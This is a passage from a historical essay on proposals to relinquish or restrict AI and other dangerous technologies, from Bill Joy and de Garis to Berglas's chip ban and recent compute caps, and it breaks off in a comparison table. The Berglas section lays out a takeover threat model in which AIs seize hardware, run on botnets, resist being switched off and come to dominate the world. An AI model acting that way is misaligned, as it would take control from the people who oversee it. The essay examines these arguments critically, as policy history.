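The extropians, a group of technological optimists with a busy mailing list, were among the first people to discuss these ideas. In August 1997 Nick Bostrom wrote there that the first country to master nanotechnology would probably gain control of the world. Gubrud thought this unlikely because he expected several countries to get the technology at about the same time and nuclear weapons to keep deterring an attack. Grant (1997), in a reply headed *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, mocked Bostrom's claim by imagining the same sentence written in 1937 about the first nuclear power and in 1337 about gunpowder.

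Two days later, the programmer Hal Finney told the list about an interview de Garis had given to Wired magazine (Finney 1997, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*). He compared de Garis with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected intelligent machines to settle in space but thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time. Finney seemed more amused than alarmed, remarking that de Garis, who was then working on a brain of a million neurons, had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

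Another robot builder, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, warned in his book *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines might come to dominate people. In 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in Warwick's arm, and he argued that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines, which made him a Cyborg in de Garis's terms.

AGI researchers accepted de Garis as a colleague. They gave him a place at their 2008 conference, and he edited a journal issue on artificial brains with Ben Goertzel. When he asked audiences at his talks to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, he expected about 10% to side with the Cosmists and say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, though, and de Garis himself guessed that most people would side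 with the Terrans once the danger seemed real.

By 2012 de Garis had retired from brain building and was teaching himself advanced mathematics. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI*, an interview page (Danaylov, 2012), he still predicted the war. He also believed that two Hollywood films due in 2013 would make "species dominance" a mainstream issue by 2014. That was too early, and other forecasts of his were also wrong. In 2001 he had predicted that within ten to twenty years people would be spending hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brainlike computers, more than the world economy produces. Chips did not reach one bit per atom by 2020, and the AI systems that eventually alarmed the public did not come from copying the brain with molecular robots.

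Other parts of the forecast look better in 2026. Demands to slow or halt advanced AI entered ordinary politics much as he described, after many people had used the machines and watched them improve. He was also right that the economic interests behind AI would make it hard to stop. His point about evolved circuits also applies to today's neural networks, which developers train rather than evolve but still do not fully understand.

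De Garis also expected the United States and China to compete over intelligent machines because neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead. This part of his forecast is closer to Gubrud's argument than to the artilect war, since the rivals are states that both want the technology. Such rivalry is now a standard subject for security analysts. In September 2025 RAND, an American research organisation that advises on defence, published a collection of essays on it, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

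The camps de Garis predicted have hardly appeared. Some people hope that machines will succeed humanity, but most who want to build AGI say that it will benefit people, and most who want to restrict it are asking for laws. There have been isolated attacks on AI researchers and firms, but no two armed movements are preparing to exterminate each other. De Garis placed his war in the second half of this century, so events have not refuted his forecast. But he also assumed that decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and superhuman ones. If progress is much faster, his own reasoning implies that the artilect war would not take place.

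## Bill Joy, Bill McKibben and the debate over relinquishment, 2000 to 2005

Bill Joy reached a much larger public than de Garis, who spoke mainly to people who already found intelligent machines exciting. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had worked on the programming language Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) asked people to relinquish the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. That July, Karin (2000), who ran an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had also made his case at the Aspen Institute and on CNN.

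### Self-replication and small groups

Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots or turn into them. Joy had always considered sentient robots science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and began to read about what might go wrong.

In his main argument, Joy compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a molecule-sized machine might copy itself, so a single accident could keep growing without anyone's help. Joy knew about runaway copying from computer networks, where the worst result was a disabled machine or network, but in the physical world it could kill. He quoted a warning from Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, that artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within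 days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem.

Joy thought that individuals or small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He also thought governments would find the new technologies harder to control, because companies were developing them for profit, in many small steps that each looked sensible.

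This reasoning fits engineered germs best. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) mentions Australian researchers who, while trying to make a viral contraceptive, created a strain of mousepox that was 100% lethal to mice. Self-copying nanomachines, by contrast, still do not exist. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, cited calculations that such machines would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

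### How much of the essay concerned intelligent machines

The title and opening pages of Joy's essay were about intelligent machines, but he treated them as one of three dangers and explained nanotechnology in more detail. Until 1999 he had believed that chips would stop improving in about 2010. Advances in molecular electronics then persuaded him that progress could continue for another thirty years, which would make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as those of 2000 (twenty doublings, one every eighteen months). He thought this might be enough power for an intelligent robot, and that it would then be a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

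Joy took his account of what would happen next from Hans Moravec, who had written that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy also quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, whose crimes he condemned, about growing dependence on machines.

Like de Garis, Joy predicted machine intelligence from growth in computing power with little argument for the connection. He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable and concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. That is a good reason to expect a faulty AGI, but also a reason to doubt that anyone could write one by 2030. Even so, the 2030 date seems much less eccentric in 2026 than it did to his critics.

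His two general arguments apply unevenly to AI. An AGI would be a program, so it could copy itself without a robot body, but Joy had dismissed copying inside computer networks as a nuisance. His point about small groups has fitted AI poorly so far, because the most capable systems have required enormous spending on chips. Small groups can still run a copy of a finished system, which costs far less.

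### The atomic scientists and Joy's request

Joy thought the physicists who built the atomic bomb had shown how a project can continue after its original purpose is gone. They began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of them suggested stopping, but Robert Oppenheimer argued for going on. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, because the first test was close.

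The physicists had also worried that the test might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy wrote that a revised calculation put the chance of this at three in a million. According to Hughes, three in a million was instead the highest risk the physicist Arthur Compton would accept, and the team had ruled out the danger by the time of the test.

The Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that scientists had to act before a race began. He thought the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, had started about fifteen years too late, and he wanted similar meetings on the new technologies at once.

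Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. The first was settling in space, but most people would stay behind, and the rest might take the danger with them. The second was building defences, such as Drexler's proposed "immune system" of protective nanomachines, but Joy expected a defence that powerful to be dangerous itself, since it might attack the living things it was meant to protect. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

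Joy wanted to enforce such limits through inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites. Companies would have to reveal more about their work, so he suggested new legal protection for their trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. Von Weizsäcker had demanded an oath in 1968, but Joy combined his with inspections, which rely less on individual conscience.

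Joy did not say which research should stop. He wrote that people would understand what to relinquish once they agreed on what they wanted, and he admitted that inspectors would have trouble wherever forbidden work resembled permitted work. He was most afraid of machines that replicate, which suggests where he would have set the limit for nanotechnology, but he gave no comparable indication for AI.

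According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that Joy wanted people to judge technologies in advance when they cannot even agree on whether cars have been good for society. This is a fair objection to weighing every effect of an invention, but a regulator can refuse to license a dangerous experiment without knowing its total effect on society. And if foresight is really that poor, nobody can promise that the experiment is safe either.

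### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil and Joy agreed about much of the danger, although people often paired them as the optimist and the pessimist. They disagreed about how much technology to give up. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil called Dertouzos shortsighted for doubting that machines were getting smarter.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, described several levels of relinquishment. People could renounce all technology, which he considered neither desirable nor feasible. They could abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, but he thought this was untenable too, because nanotechnology was the result of a general trend toward smaller devices, and countless projects were contributing to it for different reasons. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which bans specific dangerous things and lets the rest of the field continue.

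His best example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. A related rule would ban replicators that carry their own instructions. In the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, so a machine that escaped could not multiply. These rules are far more precise than anything in Joy's essay, and they would do little to hinder medicine or industry.

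Kurzweil argued that broader bans would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, would be economic suicide for any country or company that observed them, and would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The last reason is the most relevant to safety. Kurzweil expected secret work to continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but people working in secret have trouble recruiting colleagues, buying equipment and raising money. A secret programme run by a large state is a more serious possibility.

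Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence that people could manage self-copying technology. Some had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved as the attacks did, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He added that people would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. But defenders learned from thousands of attacks they survived. Average damage is a poor guide to a technology whose worst accident might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to improve the defences.

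Fine-grained relinquishment also needs a specific thing to ban, and *Promise and Peril* does not name one for AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil thought partial relinquishment and defensive research might not be enough for AGI, and that perhaps no strategy available at the time could guarantee its safety. He expected machine intelligence to be closely integrated into society, so he thought the best protection was to foster good values in society and hope the machines would reflect them.

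### Whether society would adapt in time

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left people out of his forecast. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that futurists of the 1950s had expected every home to have a small nuclear power plant. Protesters, regulators, worried scientists and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable in early 1999, but within about a year consumers were boycotting it and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds.

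These examples show that public opposition can slow a profitable technology, which Vinge had thought impossible. But they support Joy more than Brown and Duguid acknowledged. Nuclear power slowed partly because people campaigned against it, and Joy was trying to start a campaign. Brown and Duguid partly conceded this when they compared him to Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings had helped to prevent the futures they predicted.

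Public pressure does not always lead to the safest option. Hughes noted that environmentalists had condemned Monsanto's sterile seeds, although sterility was the best way to stop modified genes from spreading to other plants. Much of the opposition to nuclear power came after accidents, which would be too late if the first serious accident killed everyone. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that self-replication posed a profound challenge but still wanted to see it in its social context.

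John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid were confident that robots were no threat. They wrote in 2000 that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists saw the first step of a development and assumed the rest were trivial. This was a reasonable criticism of Joy's leap from fast chips to a robot species. But their confidence depended on limits that no longer hold. In 2026 AI systems learn, converse and do advanced mathematics.

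### Max More's defence of progress

Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, opposed relinquishment more strongly than Kurzweil did. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called it unworkable and "ethically appalling".

More thought relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. He argued that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only some countries held back, he thought, the responsible ones would disarm and leave the most powerful tools to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to move faster so that they could defend themselves. But only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, because treaties, inspections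 and alliances persuaded many others to do without them. That record would not be good enough for a machine that could kill everyone if a single country built it, but it does not justify More's putting the chance of success at "practically zero".

More argued on ethical grounds that delay would also cause deaths. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity" and thought that nanotechnology and genetic engineering might end it. As a rough comparison, about 50 million people died each year around 2000, so a moratorium that postponed a complete cure for death by ten years would lead to the deaths of at most 500 million people, or about 8% of those then alive. Counting only people then alive, the moratorium would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. Joy had cited a philosopher's estimate that the total risk was at least 30%,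 so a reduction that large is not an absurd hope. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend on More's assumptions, because everyone then alive would eventually die without the cure.

So the dispute depends largely on whether relinquishment would lower the risk. If it would not lower it at all, as More believed, any delay is a pure loss. But he also wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and human progress above mere survival. People may take that view of their own lives, but it is a weaker reason for exposing billions of others to a risk they have not agreed to.

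More acknowledged that superintelligent AI might run out of control and said that extropians had to keep working on the problem. He thought AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because the goal always seemed to get further away as researchers made progress. He mainly argued that people should absorb the machines' abilities into their own bodies and institutions so that there would be no contest between "us" and "them". De Garis's objection to the Cyborgs, that the electronic part of such a hybrid would dwarf the brain, also applies to More's proposal.

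### Bill McKibben's *Enough*

Bill McKibben, known for his environmental book *The End of Nature*, objected to the same technologies mainly for what they would do to human life if they worked. His 2003 book *Enough* is mainly about the genetic engineering of children. In it, he imagines an engineered girl who finds herself unaccountably happy at sixteen. She cannot be sure whether she is falling in love or an artificial chromosome that her parents bought is raising her serotonin. McKibben concludes that she would have lost her last chance of creating meaning for her life.

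Margaret Atwood set out the rest of McKibben's argument in a sympathetic review for The New York Review of Books. Parents would feel compelled to buy the latest improvements, so each generation of children would be out of date before it grew up. An engineered child would not know whether an achievement was her own. McKibben accepted medical treatments for inherited disease, including the selection of embryos without a faulty gene, but he opposed adding new genes.

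McKibben then extended this case to machines. Spirituality & Practice quotes his remark that "the robotic engineers are hard at work making sure we'll be surpassed". In his view, human effort would lose its point if machines did everything better, much as it would for a child whose talents had been genetically engineered. According to the publisher's description of *Enough*, genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology each threaten to take people past a point of no return. AI was only a small part of the book, and McKibben did not separately explain how anyone would stop it. His reasoning is closer to Weizenbaum's than to Joy's, because it would apply even to an AGI that was perfectly safe.

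The most hostile review was Ronald Bailey's *Enough Already* in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that had earlier mocked Joy as "the perfect authority to book on TV". Bailey argued that nobody can choose their own genes anyway, and that better health and a better memory would give children more freedom. He also saw no need for a collective decision, since people who disliked a technology could refuse to use it. That is a serious argument about genetic engineering, although competition between parents would make refusal difficult. It fails for AGI, because people who refuse to use a dangerous machine are no safer from it than anyone else.

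### Five precedents for giving up a technology

McKibben had to show that societies could reject a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy list five of his examples and answer each in a phrase, but the examples deserve more attention because they suggest when relinquishment succeeds.

Ming China gave up long-distance seafaring in the 15th century. Between 1405 and about 1430, Admiral Zheng He had led at least seven voyages as far as Arabia and East Africa, with about 300 ships and nearly 30,000 people. In McKibben's version of the story, as reported by Reason, later emperors burned the fleet, destroyed its records and made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts. Bailey objected that China's rulers, not its people, had made this choice. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that China now has a large navy. The policy lasted while China had no strong rival at sea, and its harm became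 clear later, when China faced European warships.

Japan turned away from firearms in the 17th century. McKibben attributed this to the samurai, who found guns crude because any peasant could use one. Bailey thought this proved his own point, since a warrior class was protecting its power. Guns never disappeared completely, because the government kept some gunsmiths at work and villagers used muskets to scare animals away from crops. Still, Japan went without modern firearms for about two centuries, during which one government controlled the whole country and faced little threat from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly, and it later fought in the Second World War. Rival states developing AI have no single government over them, and they face threats from one another.

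In a more recent case, the United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, and other Western countries did the same. Farmers had other insecticides, so they could still control pests without it. Some countries still spray DDT indoors against malaria, where a substitute may be less effective or more expensive.

The agreement on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, is the best of the five precedents. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, every country eventually joined, and production nearly ended. Here too, industry had substitutes. Cheating could also be detected. When emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air. Air measurements would not reveal an AGI project, though large data centres are visible in other ways.

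Genetically modified crops are the weakest example, because their rejection in Europe did little to stop the technology elsewhere. Many European consumers and governments rejected them, but American farmers grow them on a huge scale, and Hughes noted that the World Trade Organization was ruling against European import restrictions.

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody had ever permanently relinquished a general technology with as many uses as AGI would have. This seems right, but a temporary ban can still be useful. Two centuries without AGI, like the two centuries without modern firearms, would give researchers time to make it safe. AGI may also have closer substitutes than they suggested. If narrow AI could provide most of the medical and economic benefits, people would lose less by giving up AGI, provided that regulators could tell the two apart.

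*"Please, sir, could I have less?"*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, says McKibben admitted that only authoritarian governments had had much success in denying progress. The Chinese and Japanese cases fit that claim, but democracies led the way in restricting DDT and CFCs.

### Hughes on bans and borders

Joy had relied on a different precedent, the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and the 1972 treaty that followed. He called it a "shining example of relinquishment". Hughes replied that the Soviet Union and several other signatories had secretly expanded their weapons programmes after signing. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both refused to let international agencies inspect their laboratories freely. The Soviet programme shows why relinquishment needed the much stronger verification Joy had asked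 for, but governments were willing to accept very little.

Hughes took the danger as seriously as Joy did. He rejected relinquishment because the same research produces weapons and cures, and because countries that gave it up could not develop defences against those that cheated. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also argued that outlawing a technology merely moves it to other countries, and that giving up biological weapons is a poor model for giving up AGI, because no country had to give up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, whereas AGI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work.

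The objection that research would move abroad is strong against a national ban but fails against one that every country enforces. Hughes's own alternative to relinquishment relied on international agencies that could inspect laboratories and punish violations with measures ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Agencies that powerful could enforce a ban as well as safety rules, and Hughes conceded that his plan might sound as quixotic as relinquishment. Its advantage was political, because governments might accept inspections more readily if they could keep the technology's benefits.

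Goertzel and Pitt also pointed out the lack of a clear line between what to allow and what to forbid. This is a harder problem, and it affects regulation as much as a ban. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI and wanted to monitor the whole information network for signs of "self-willed" machines, much as existing groups watch for computer viruses. Since then, the most advanced AI has come to depend on very large data centres, which gives inspectors somewhere to look but does not settle what to forbid.

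### Joy after the essay

Joy complained in the essay that many people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent", and in 2001 he was still complaining of silence in the technology industry. He kept writing and speaking on the subject and, according to Dixon in *Manifest Technology*, called for wider public discussion. He did not found an organisation or draft a treaty. He left Sun in 2003 and later became a venture capitalist.

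Joy made his most specific later demand in October 2005, in a New York Times article he wrote with Kurzweil. Scientists had published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, and Joy and Kurzweil called it a recipe for bioterrorism. Hughes quotes their appeal for international agreements "to limit such publications". This would restrict knowledge, as Joy had wanted, but only one kind of document, which fit Kurzweil's wish to leave the rest of biology unrestricted.

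Joy then softened his tone. In a TED talk, he discussed technologies that inspired him as well as those that worried him. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, summed up the talk as "Proceed with caution" and wrote that Joy became a cautiously optimistic agnostic after 2006.

By then Joy's essay had made relinquishment a familiar word among people who discussed future technology. Hughes thought the essay had little effect on policy but had strengthened what he called a neo-Luddite movement against nanotechnology and biotechnology, and had alerted watchdog groups. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. Nobody organised a comparable campaign about AI. In July 2015 Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told the journal *Science* that he knew of no large movement for regulation inside or outside the field, "because we don't know how to write such regulation",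 according to Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us Revisited* (2015).

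## Anthony Berglas's proposal to stop making faster computers, 2008 to 2012

Bill Joy never said which AI research he wanted people to give up. Anthony Berglas, who found Joy's essay "rambly and rather egotistical", thought nobody could stop the research, so he proposed limiting the computers that AI would run on. Berglas put the first version of his paper online in 2008 and a ninth draft in January 2012. He wanted the law to ban the production of faster chips and, ideally, the world to replace its computers with much weaker ones.

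### Natural selection among machines

Like Good, Berglas expected an intelligence explosion once a computer could program about as well as a person. He used evolutionary reasoning to predict what goals the resulting machines would have.

Berglas argued that people love their children because ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, and that they help each other because people who refused to help got no help in return. He thought an AI would have neither motive, because it could copy itself onto another computer instead of having children and use extra hardware to run more of its own mind instead of relying on a tribe. AIs that seized hardware from rivals would become more intelligent, and so better at seizing more, while those that lost their hardware would disappear. Berglas expected one AI to end up controlling the world, and he doubted that it would spare even 1% of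 the world's resources for people.

Berglas liked to say that the AI that is good at world domination is good at world domination. This is true by definition, so it cannot show that such an AI will exist. For the argument to work, there must also be many AIs with different aims, at least one that wants control and can get it, and nobody strong enough to stop it. Selection might also favour other traits. As long as people decide which programs to copy, useful and obedient ones should spread, as Butler had expected of machines in general.

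Berglas's best answer is that the people who choose the programs are also competing. Politicians, companies and armies would want AIs that beat their rivals' AIs, and would give them competitive goals. He also argued that controlling the world helps with almost any goal, even studying the universe or prolonging human life. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on evolution.

Like de Garis, he doubted that people could simply turn a dangerous AI off. It might belong to another company or government, or run on a botnet, a network of computers that someone has secretly taken over. Even if one team kept its AI confined, a less disciplined team would build another.

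Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a "Friendly AI", designed from the start not to harm people. If the first AI was friendly, its head start might let it prevent anyone from building an unfriendly one. Berglas called this "probably just wishful thinking", because an AI had nothing to gain from being friendly and evolution was too strong a force. Neither is really a reason to reject Yudkowsky's proposal. An AI that cares about people does not need a reward for helping them, and selection requires competitors, which the first AI would prevent. Berglas's own story ends with a single intelligence that has no serious rivals. His other objection is harder to answer. He doubted that people could check that an AI was friendly, because they would not understand what a mind so far beyond theirs was thinking.

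De Garis had thought that humanity's replacement by machines might be worth it. Berglas granted that people could celebrate this as the next step in evolution, and that love was only a product of evolution. But he had two small daughters, and he wrote that "AI means their death, so it matters to me."

### Why Berglas chose chips

Berglas suggested outlawing more powerful hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy write in their survey that he also suggested "stopping AGI research", but this is wrong. He compared preventing people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge. He thought that once the field was close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job. He added that a limit on hardware need not prevent research into Friendly AI and "just gives us more time", which he hoped would be a few decades or centuries. He expected Friendly AI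 to fail, so it is a little unclear what he wanted the time for, but a delay that long would at least have let his daughters live out their lives.

Chips are much harder to make than programs. They require large investments, very pure silicon, precise machinery and teams with many specialities, so nobody can make an advanced one in a garage. Berglas cited nuclear fuel as a precedent. He wrote that a crude atomic bomb is relatively easy to build for anyone who has the fuel, but that the fuel is very hard to make and governments control it fairly well. He thought that however high petrol prices rose, people would refuse to have plutonium scattered throughout society, even to power safe, affordable cars.

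The comparison has two weaknesses. Restricting plutonium did not require people to give up everyday possessions, whereas people already owned about a billion personal computers in 2008 and depended on them. Also, physics sets a minimum amount of fuel for a nuclear bomb, but nobody knows the minimum amount of computation for an AGI, and a better program could need much less than an earlier one.

### A brain, a genome and a computer from 1990

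Berglas made three estimates, starting with the computing power of a brain. He wrote that a desktop computer could recognise speech almost as well as a person, and that the brain areas responsible for recognising speech take up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. If the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size, the whole brain does at most 10,000 times as much as one desktop.

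He called this analysis crude, and its estimate could be too high or too low. In a brain of 1,300 cubic centimetres, 0.01% is 0.13 cubic centimetres, which is smaller than a pea, and the areas he named are far larger. If they make up 1% of the brain, the estimate falls to 100 desktops. But the speech programs of the time turned sounds into words without understanding them, so a desktop did only part of what the brain does with speech. If that part was a thousandth of the whole, the estimate should be multiplied by 1,000.

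Still, the estimate agreed with earlier work. Ten thousand is about 13 doublings, so if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a single desktop would match a brain about 20 years after 2008. Moravec (1998) had also predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. But by Berglas's own figures, anyone who could link 10,000 desktops already had that much power in 2008, so a freeze on faster chips would have come too late. This is why he also wanted to destroy existing processors.

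Berglas next estimated how much "software" separates humans from chimpanzees. The human genome holds about 700 megabytes of information, which fits on a CD. He took 1.5% of it to encode genes, guessed that 10% of those genes had to do with intelligence, and put the difference between the two species at 1%:

700 megabytes × 1.5% × 10% × 1% ≈ 0.01 megabytes

That is as much information as a few pages of text. Berglas concluded that a few clever insights might solve AI suddenly, and that superhuman intelligence might not be much harder to produce than human intelligence.

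The calculation leaves out the DNA outside genes, some of which controls when and where genes are active. The two species differ in about 5% of this DNA, by Berglas's own figures. Including all of it, with the same guess of 10%, adds about 3.4 megabytes, more than 300 times his answer. Much of that DNA probably does nothing, so the true figure may lie in between.

A deeper problem is that the size of a change is weak evidence of how hard it is to find, or of how large the program it changes is. Evolution made a small change to an ape's brain, but programmers had no comparable program to start from. A small change can also greatly increase the hardware needed. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few genetic changes may be enough to make a brain grow larger. If much of the difference in intelligence comes from the extra brain, hardware matters more than Berglas's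 estimate suggests. This would weaken his claim about a few insights but strengthen his case for limiting chips. Modern language models support both conclusions, since a short program can define and train one, but the training takes an enormous amount of computation.

Berglas suggested a ceiling of 10 megahertz (10 million cycles per second) for processors, with 1 megabyte of memory. This was about what a desktop had in 1990, and a thousandth of the power of computers in his time. He thought it was more than enough for nearly all useful applications except games with high-definition graphics, and he asked whether such games were worth the annihilation of humanity. But the ceiling would also have ruled out smartphones, video calls and much of medical imaging.

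The limit might not have been low enough, either. If a brain equals 10,000 desktops and each desktop equals 1,000 of the permitted machines, 10 million permitted machines equal a brain. Replacing a billion personal computers one for one would leave enough computing power for 100 brains. Slow connections would make it hard to combine so many machines, but Berglas warned about botnets, and his proposal did not restrict how many computers people could link.

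Leaving AI research unrestricted would create another danger, because programmers might improve AI software for decades while computer speeds stayed capped. Anyone who then built a fast computer, or had hidden one, could run the improved software on it, and AI ability might jump very suddenly.

### Gwern Branwen on chip factories

Berglas spent only a paragraph on why chips would be easy to control. Gwern Branwen examined the question at length in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, which Branwen wrote before coming across Berglas's paper. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen argued that governments could slow this progress by regulating chip factories.

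Around 2012, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. About 20 manufacturers could produce an older generation of chips, but only five could produce the newest. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese company TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Such a factory is also enormous and uses tens of megawatts of electricity, so it would be difficult to run in secret.

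Branwen thought it would not matter much if regulation drove chip production into many small workshops. Chips are cheap only when factories make them in huge numbers, so small workshops would raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulators would want.

Branwen also used the nuclear comparison, but more carefully than Berglas. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people expected in 1945, and those that acquired them late mostly have crude ones. A country that secretly made some ordinary chips would not defeat a policy of slowing Moore's law, because it would have to keep doubling their performance every couple of years. North Korea managed to build a few small bombs, but doubling their number or power every 18 months would soon bankrupt it.

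Politics was the weak point. Branwen thought China was unlikely to join, because its government depended on economic growth and distrusted international agreements. Slower chip progress would also keep computers expensive for poor countries, and Branwen did not claim to have shown that the benefits were worth it.

Branwen's purpose also differed from Berglas's. Branwen asks whether governments could delay brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks. The essay cites estimates that this would take between 10^18 and 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much detail the copy needs. Berglas's figure for the brain works out at a few times 10^13. An AGI based on clever algorithms might need much less power than an emulation, so a limit on chips would delay it less. This weakens Berglas's proposal, because a hardware limit does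 least to block the route to AGI he feared, a sudden insight by a small team.

### Berglas gives up on the idea

Berglas eventually abandoned the proposal. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that he told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They do not give his reason. He must have changed his mind between the January 2012 draft and the survey's publication in December 2014.

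In February 2015 Berglas published a book, *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*. According to the publisher's description, the book keeps the argument from natural selection and predicts that intelligent machines will develop from a series of increasingly clever software tools. The description doesn't mention a limit on chips.

### Compute caps since 2023

Berglas gave up on his proposal shortly before limits on hardware became more practical. In 2012 he wrote that the speed of computers rarely held back AI, and that the real obstacle was not knowing how to write the software. Researchers then found that training larger neural networks on more data produced much more capable systems, and the most advanced training runs came to need thousands of specialised chips.

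*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make this computing power, or "compute", a good target for regulation. Inspectors can detect it because large data centres use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular user, whereas it is much harder to keep a program from spreading. Regulators can measure it, and a few companies dominate several steps of production. Branwen had already described the concentration of chip making, but in 2012 an AI project did not need a large, visible collection of chips.

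In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute with enriched uranium, much as Berglas did. He thinks AI chips are easier to manage than uranium because makers can build locks into them. A chip could, for example, prove roughly where it is by replying to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. A chip could also stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence.

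Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI system at 10^27 operations, more than anyone had used to train a system by March 2025. He would also cap a running system's speed at 10^20 operations per second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a lower limit. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an answer on the book's website, they suggest that it should be illegal to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. They would rather set the limit too low than too high, because a low limit would keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while they say that one set too high would lead to everyone's death.

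*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would allow up to 16 H100s or equivalent chips outside monitored sites and prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and developers had already exceeded it with models they released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1.

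The table compares these limits with Berglas's, assuming that his computer performs one operation per cycle and that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second. The comparison is rough because the limits apply to different things.

| Proposal | What the limit applies to | Operations per second | Multiple of Berglas's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglas | One computer | 10^7 | 1 |
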